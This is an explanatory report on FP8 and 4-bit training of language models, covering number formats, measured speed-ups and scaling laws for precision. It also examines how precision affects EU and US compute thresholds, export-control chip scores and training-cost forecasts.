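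Suppose the largest gradient in a tensor is 1, and one block contains only gradients near 0.000001. If the software multiplies the whole tensor by 448, the small gradients become 0.000448, which E4M3 rounds to zero. E5M2 would allow a factor of 57,344, which raises them to 0.057, well within its range. If each block has its own factor, the software can multiply the small block by about 448 million, and E4M3 then keeps it at full precision. E5M2's extra exponent bit would then help only if values within one block differed by a factor of several hundred thousand, while E4M3's extra mantissa bit halves the rounding error of almost every value.

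E5M2 still has uses outside such recipes. When Fishman and colleagues stored both of Adam's running averages in FP8 in a test on a 100-million-parameter model, training matched the baseline only with E4M3 for the average gradient and E5M2 for the average squared gradient.

DeepSeek compared its FP8 recipe with BF16 on models of 16 and 230 billion parameters before using it for DeepSeek-V3. The accuracy loss stayed below 0.25%, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). *To FP8 and Back Again* is sceptical of such recipes, arguing that DeepSeek would not have written its own low-level code if earlier ones had been stable enough to save money, and that new ones may suit only the architectures on which their developers tuned them.

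Results from a second developer, Inclusion AI, partly answer this. It trained its Ling 2.0 models with the same block sizes and used E4M3 throughout most linear layers, as *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes. The largest, Ling-1T, is a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters, about 51 billion of which are active at a time because each token passes through only a few of its many sub-networks. In a comparison across 900 billion tokens, its loss stayed within 0.25% of a BF16 run's and differed by about 0.1% on average. The full training run used 20 trillion tokens, so the comparison covers less than 5% of it and could have missed a late divergence.

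Inclusion AI also monitored FP8 errors during training by recomputing operations in higher precision. It tracked underflow, the share of values that become zero on conversion, and distortion, which measures how closely a converted matrix matches the original. In the smallest model, errors in the activations and gradients stayed acceptably low, which supports using E4M3 for both. In the last layers, errors were higher in the multiplication that produces the weight gradients. The developers judged this harmless because weight gradients go straight to the optimiser, so their errors do not build up from layer to layer.

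### Measured speed-ups

The table compares training speeds with that of BF16. The peak ratio is the theoretical gain for matrix multiplication. NVIDIA measured its own figures with 8-billion-parameter models on the B200, a Blackwell chip. The figure for DeepSeek's recipe is an NVIDIA estimate that Lockwood reports in notes on a 2025 conference talk.

| Source | Chip | Format | Peak ratio | Measured ratio |
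|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | H100 | FP8, including optimiser and network traffic | 2 | 1.75 |
| Fishman and colleagues | Gaudi 2 | FP8, stable version | 2 | 1.34 |
| Lockwood | Hopper | FP8, DeepSeek's recipe | 2 | 1.38 |
| NVIDIA | B200 | FP8, one factor per tensor | 2 | 1.33 |
| NVIDIA | B200 | MXFP8 | 2 | 1.32 |
| NVIDIA | B200 | NVFP4 | 4 | 1.59 |

The result from Peng and colleagues stands out because they used FP8 for much more than multiplication. Their system was also 37% faster than NVIDIA's library, which implies that the library was only about 1.28 times as fast as BF16. The other 8-bit speedups are close to the 1.25 to 1.33 times reported in *μnit Scaling*.

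Methods that keep FP8 training stable can reduce its speed advantage. On Gaudi 2, the FP8 version that diverged was 37% faster than BF16. Leaving SwiGLU's output in BF16 reduced the gain to 27%, while scaling each channel separately instead gave 34%. Block scaling adds work on Hopper chips, where software must take partial results out of the matrix units to apply the scales. Blackwell applies them in hardware. Lockwood's notes give a gain of 50% to 60% for MXFP8 on Blackwell, but NVIDIA's measurement in the table is well below that.

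For Ling-1T, FP8 raised utilisation (useful operations as a share of the chip's peak rate) by only about 15%. FP8's memory savings can matter as much as its faster arithmetic. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) estimates that FP8 saves about 16 gigabytes of activation memory per chip for DeepSeek-V3. A developer can use that memory for larger batches or to store results that the chip would otherwise have to recompute.

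### Is 8 bits the optimum?

Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, predicted that the best precision for training is around 7 to 8 bits. They build on a standard formula for a language model's loss L, in which N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments:

$$L = A N^{-\alpha} + B D^{-\beta} + E$$

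Their version replaces N with a smaller "effective" parameter count, which shrinks as precision falls. They take training compute to be proportional to N × D × the number of bits. Going from 16 to 8 bits halves the compute and barely reduces the effective count, so a developer can use the saved compute for a larger model or more data. Further cuts reduce the effective count more steeply. They estimate that below 4 bits, a model would need more than four times as many parameters to compensate.

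If computing time falls more slowly than the bit count, as the measured speed-ups suggest, the optimum moves towards higher precision. The number format also matters. Kumar and colleagues fitted their law to integers, although they found a similar optimum in another number type. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that the law fits low-bit floating-point training poorly, and put the optimum between 4 and 8 bits. It also found that the optimum rises with the computing budget, whereas Kumar and colleagues had found that it did not depend on the budget. *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026), a mathematical analysis of a simplified training method, concludes that low precision need not set a lower limit on the error as models and training runs grow. How fast the error falls depends on where in the calculation the rounding happens.

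### Training in 4 bits

*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports that NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4 and compared it with an FP8 version. The NVFP4 model's loss was less than 1% higher for most of the run. The gap grew to slightly more than 1.5% near the end, when the developers lowered the learning rate, as is usual.

Scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, were almost equal, at 62.58% for NVFP4 and 62.62% for FP8. NVFP4 scored higher on one set of school mathematics problems (92.27% against 89.08%) and lower on two coding tests, by 2.5 and 3.2 points.

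The coding differences may be noise. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) trained two other models three times each with NVIDIA's recipe. Between repeats, average coding scores varied by about 6% of their value, while loss varied by less than 0.1%. The loss gap in the 12-billion-parameter run is therefore almost certainly real, although the benchmarks are too noisy to show its effect.

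The 12-billion-parameter model was not entirely in 4 bits. NVIDIA kept 16% of the linear layers in BF16, in the first two blocks and the last eight, because training diverged when every linear layer used NVFP4. Attention, embeddings and normalisation also stayed at 16 or 32 bits. The recipe needed three further techniques:

- **Stochastic rounding** sends a gradient up or down at random, with odds that make the average correct. In E2M1, 0.2 becomes 0 in 60% of cases and 0.5 in 40%. Ordinary rounding would always give 0, and such errors add up over a long run.
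- **Random Hadamard transforms** mix 16 neighbouring values so that an outlier spreads across all of them. A block with one value of 16 and fifteen zeros becomes sixteen values of 4 or −4. Applying the same transform to both inputs of a multiplication leaves the exact product unchanged.
- **Two-dimensional scaling** gives each square of 16 by 16 weights one scale. The forward pass reads the weights along rows and the backward pass along columns, so with one-dimensional blocks the same weight could round to two different values.

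NVIDIA removed these techniques one at a time and found that each removal made the loss worse. But Agrusa and colleagues improved the result by replacing two-dimensional scaling with one-dimensional scaling. With this and other changes, the loss after a trillion tokens was just under 1.2% higher than with BF16 in an 8-billion-parameter model, and 0.81% higher in a mixture-of-experts model with 31.6 billion parameters. Even with the improved recipe, training diverged after 300 billion tokens when all layers of the smaller model were in 4 bits. The ranking of the recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker ones often looked better at first.

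Training in 4 bits also involves a trade-off between speed and quality. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, Hu (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter models on up to 160 billion tokens. Training with NVIDIA's library, with the last four blocks kept in BF16, was 1.44 times as fast as training in BF16 and ended with a loss 0.87% higher. Hu's own MXFP4 code was almost twice as fast as BF16, but its loss was 2.11% higher.

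These results show that 4-bit training can work. Kumar and colleagues did not dispute that, but they predicted it would use compute less efficiently than training in about 8 bits. NVIDIA measured NVFP4 as 20% faster than FP8, so 4-bit training is more efficient only if 20% more training makes up for a loss gap of around 1%. Neither NVIDIA nor Agrusa and colleagues tested this directly. NVIDIA found that switching to BF16 for the last part of training reduces the gap.

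### What developers disclose about released models

NVIDIA has released models trained in NVFP4. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes NVFP4 training of a model with 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, on 25 trillion tokens. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports a test of how much NVFP4 raised the loss of a later model. The developers copied the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and continued training each copy in BF16. After another 74 billion tokens, the loss in NVFP4 was higher than in BF16 by 0.33%, 0.34% and 0.03% respectively. These gaps may understate the full effect of training in 4 bits, because each BF16 copy started from weights that NVFP4 training had produced.

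*Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (2026) mentions rumours that OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-120B in 4 bits, but notes that there is no public documentation of the model's training configuration.

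## How does precision affect FLOP counts, compute thresholds and cost forecasts?

A training run takes the same number of operations in FP8 as in BF16. Lower precision shortens the run and reduces its cost, but doesn't affect whether it crosses a legal threshold stated in operations. US export controls, by contrast, score a chip by its speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on.

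### The same count in less time

In a dense language model, every token passes through all the parameters. Training one takes approximately this many operations:

$$C \approx 6 \cdot P \cdot D$$

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the three matrix multiplications that each layer needs in a training step, one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Each of them uses one multiplication and one addition per parameter per token. The formula does not include bit length.

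A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP on 10,000 H100s takes 29 days at 40% utilisation of the chips' 16-bit peak. That peak is 989 TFLOP/s, so each chip performs about 396 trillion useful operations per second. The costs below assume $2 per chip-hour, a price from Jack Clark's *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024).

| | Days | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16, 40% of the 16-bit peak | 29 | 7.0 million | $14.0 million |
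| FP8, 40% of the FP8 peak | 15 | 3.5 million | $7.0 million |
| FP8, 1.33 times as fast as BF16 | 22 | 5.3 million | $10.6 million |

A real FP8 run is likely to take about 22 days rather than 15, because FP8 speeds up only the matrix multiplications. Most measured runs were 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as BF16. A run that is 1.33 times as fast reaches 27% of the FP8 peak, so its utilisation is lower than the BF16 run's 40% even though it finishes a week earlier.

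### How the EU counts operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. Under paragraph 125 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), all operations count equally, whatever their floating-point precision. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. According to the guidelines, the Commission can impose fines from 2 August 2026.

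Operations also count the same at any precision when they are used to generate synthetic data. A developer that generates training text with a model and keeps the text private has to count the forward passes, including those for text it discards. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token, so generating a trillion tokens with a 100-billion-parameter model adds about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, whether the model runs in 16 bits or 4.

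Developers can calculate the total from the model's architecture, for example with the formula above, or from hardware use:

$$C = N \cdot L \cdot H \cdot U$$

N is the number of chips, L is the duration in seconds, H is the peak rate of one chip, and U is the utilisation. The European Commission accepts any method that the developer judges accurate to within 30% of the reported figure.

Precision matters in this second formula because a chip has a different peak rate for each format. The guidelines do not specify which peak to use. One worked example uses 370,000 hours on H100s, a peak of 989 TFLOP/s (the 16-bit rate) and a utilisation of 50%, which gives about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The FP8 peak would give the same answer with a utilisation of 25%, because H × U is the rate the chips achieved. The estimate is wrong if it combines the peak for one format with the utilisation for another.

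### DeepSeek-V3 and the mismatched peak

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The count is therefore 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. (Using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ and put the model well above the EU threshold, which is why the Commission offers the formula only for dense models.)

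DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours for this training. It used H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak rates in these formats but slower links between chips. Each chip averaged about 343 trillion useful operations per second, or 35% of the 16-bit peak and 17% of the FP8 peak.

An outside analyst who knows only the chip-hours and that DeepSeek trained in FP8 could make either of two errors. Multiplying the FP8 peak by 35%, an ordinary utilisation for 16-bit training, gives an estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the actual count. Multiplying the 16-bit peak by 17% gives 1.6 × 10²⁴, half the actual count. Both errors are far outside the 30% margin. DeepSeek-V3 stays below the 10²⁵ threshold either way, but the first error would make a run of 6 × 10²⁴ appear to cross it, and the second would make a run of 1.5 × 10²⁵ appear to stay under it.

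An analyst who doesn't know which number format a training run used makes a smaller error by estimating its compute from the 16-bit peak. If the analyst assumes 40% of that peak, but the run used FP8 and was 1.33 times as fast as a 16-bit run, the estimate is 25% too low. Assuming 40% of the FP8 peak for a run that used BF16 makes the estimate twice as high as the true figure.

When the parameter and token counts are also known, the architecture gives an independent check on the FLOP count. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) discusses agreement between the two methods as one way to verify training runs. A discrepancy of about a factor of two would be a reason to check which peak the developer used.

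### Should an 8-bit operation count as half?

California's SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI models, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". New York's RAISE Act uses the same phrase, as did President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked. The EU's AI Act refers only to floating-point operations.

The difference between the Californian and EU wordings has little effect while developers train in floating point, but it could matter for MXINT8, which stores whole numbers that share a power-of-two scale. Operations on such numbers clearly count under the Californian wording. Under the EU's, a developer could argue that they are integer operations, and a regulator could reply that the shared scale works as an exponent. Paragraph 125 covers differences in precision but doesn't settle this. Heim and Koessler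 (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, avoid the problem by referring simply to "operations". They note that most training currently uses floating point, but that this could change.

Legislators could instead weight operations by bit length, so that an FP8 operation counts half as much as a BF16 one. This would work badly for a threshold meant to identify capable models, because a model trained in FP8 is nearly as good as one trained in BF16 with the same number of operations. A developer could perform 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations in FP8 and report a weighted total of 0.95 × 10²⁵, just under the EU threshold. Weighting would also require a separate tally for each format, and most low-precision recipes mix several within a single training step.

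Equal counting is harder to justify at 4 bits, where each operation probably contributes somewhat less to a model's capabilities. It therefore slightly overstates 4-bit runs, but this error seems tolerable for a threshold that is only used to select models for closer examination.

Weighting operations by their bit width would follow costs more closely. Heim and Koessler consider it an advantage that compute thresholds spare developers with small budgets. Cheaper formats weaken that advantage, since more developers can afford 10²⁵ operations at $10.6 million than at $14 million. Heim and Koessler propose updating the threshold over time as prices fall, which is simpler than changing the unit.

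A dollar threshold would be more sensitive to the number format. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. By the table's arithmetic, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost $140 million in BF16, about $106 million in FP8 at realistic speeds, and $70 million if FP8 doubled the speed. Better FP8 software could have taken a model out of the bill's scope without making the model less capable.

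### Why export controls multiply by bit length

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, scores chips by total processing performance (TPP). The definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

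MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies by 2 because each step counts as two operations in datasheets. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication, so summing the products in 32 bits doesn't raise a chip's score. Only dense rates count, and if a chip supports several bit lengths, its highest score applies.

The strictest controls start at a TPP of 4,800, which a chip reaches with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16. NVIDIA's older A100, at 312 TFLOP/s in 16 bits, scores 4,992. (Chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 can also fall under these controls if they pack enough performance into a small area.)

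Bit weighting makes more sense for chips than for training runs. Most chips double their speed when the bit length halves, so multiplying the two gives the same score in either format. Chip designers could easily avoid a limit on 16-bit speed alone by including only 8-bit units.

The table shows the scores of four chips. The H200 has the same peak arithmetic rates as the H100, and the MI325X has the same rates as the MI300X, but both newer chips have more and faster memory. Gaudi 3's scores use Intel's lowered peak rate.

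| Chip | Score at 16 bits | Score at 8 bits | Score at 4 bits | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H200 | 15,800 | 15,800 | none | 15,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 20,900 | none | 20,900 |
| Intel Gaudi 3 | 26,800 | 13,400 | none | 26,800 |
| NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra | 40,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its policy on chip exports to China and Macau (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). It had previously presumed that it would refuse a licence, but it now reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule lists the H200 and the MI325X as examples, and the MI325X is less than half a percent under the TPP limit. Exporters must meet further conditions, including an independent laboratory test of the chips' specifications.

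Gaudi 3 exceeds the limit, although its peak FP8 rate is lower than the H200's (1,678 TFLOP/s against 1,979). Gaudi 3 has the same peak rate at 16 bits as at 8, so its 16-bit score is twice its 8-bit score, and the higher score applies. A buyer who trains in FP8 doesn't benefit from the extra 16-bit speed that puts the chip over the limit.

A fast 4-bit mode can have the same effect. NVIDIA rates Blackwell Ultra at about 5,000 TFLOP/s in FP8 and 15,000 in NVFP4. The rate triples while the bit length halves, so the 4-bit score is 1.5 times the 8-bit score. Blackwell Ultra is far above the 21,000 limit in any format, but a 4-bit mode could put a smaller chip over it. A chip with 2,000 TFLOP/s in FP8 and 6,000 in 4 bits would score 16,000 at 8 bits and 24,000 at 4. Its maker could bring it under the limit by disabling the 4-bit mode, which would not slow FP8 training. Running 6-bit numbers at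 4-bit speed, as AMD's MI350 does, also raises a chip's score. If that speed is twice the 8-bit rate, the 6-bit score is 1.5 times the 8-bit score.

A newer rule extends TPP from single chips to whole data centres. It took effect on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The hardware news site TechPowerUp's *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers* puts the limit at roughly 750 H100s or 330 B200s. The limit for Blackwell Ultra is 200 chips, but it would be 300 if only the 8-bit score counted.

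A data centre at the export limit of 12 million TPP can perform up to 750,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. At 40% utilisation, it would need nearly 13 months to reach the EU's training threshold of 10²⁵ operations in BF16, or between nine and ten months in FP8 if FP8 training were 1.33 times as fast.

### What a new format does to cost forecasts

Estimates of what a developer would have to spend to reach the legal thresholds are widely used. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published one in 2024 that assumed H100s running in FP8 at 40% of their peak, for $2 per chip-hour. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP then takes 34.7 million chip-hours and costs $69.4 million, which Clark raised to $104 million to allow for bugs and failed attempts. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs a tenth as much.

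Clark's 40% utilisation figure is probably too high. He supported it with Google's figure of about 46% for its PaLM model, but Google trained PaLM in 16 bits and measured against a 16-bit peak. At DeepSeek-V3's 17% of the FP8 peak, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $160 million before any overruns. DeepSeek's slower links may have lowered its utilisation, so the $106 million implied by typical FP8 speed-ups is perhaps a fairer central estimate, though it is still about 50% more than Clark's.

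Clark also estimated that the same run would cost $119 million on A100s, which have no FP8 mode, assuming BF16, 60% utilisation and $0.80 per chip-hour. With Clark's other assumptions unchanged, the run would cost $140 million on H100s in BF16, so the H100's entire cost advantage in this comparison came from FP8.

A forecast for later years also needs a date by which most developers will have switched to FP8. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) found that FP16 and BF16 were each used in half of new models after about three years and became the default within five. If FP8 follows the same pattern, it would be standard by around 2028.

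Two earlier formats provide little data for a forecast, and developers disclose little about the current one. Epoch AI, a research group, could identify the training format for only 272 of 837 notable models. It used a language model to search technical reports and code, then checked the results against 194 models labelled by hand and found eight errors. The missing data are a bigger problem than those errors, because many prominent recent models come without training details and early adopters of a new format tend to be among the largest models of their year. FP8 may therefore be more common among leading developers than public data indicate.

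In May 2025, Epoch AI expected 4-bit training to follow FP8 but considered its stability a challenge. NVIDIA has since released models trained in NVFP4, a 4-bit format, so some developers may move to 4-bit training before FP8 becomes standard.

Each developer gains from switching to a new format only once, however quickly the format spreads. Suppose FP8 makes training 1.33 times as fast and takes three and a half years to reach every developer. Average training speed across the industry then rises by about 8% a year until the last developer has switched. A forecaster who extends the trend from those years will overestimate later savings. The gain is also small compared with the growth in training runs, which Heim and Koessler put at about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 1.33-fold speed-up offsets about eleven weeks of growth.

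From 8 bits, precision can be halved only three times, to 4, 2 and 1, and the predicted loss of quality is steep below 4 bits. Better software could increase the 20% that NVIDIA gained by going from FP8 to NVFP4. But if matrix multiplications take 60% of a BF16 training step, cutting their time to zero would make training only 2.5 times as fast, which is less than twice the speed of a typical FP8 run. Developers could raise this limit by using narrow formats for more of the training step, as Microsoft's team did with FP8.
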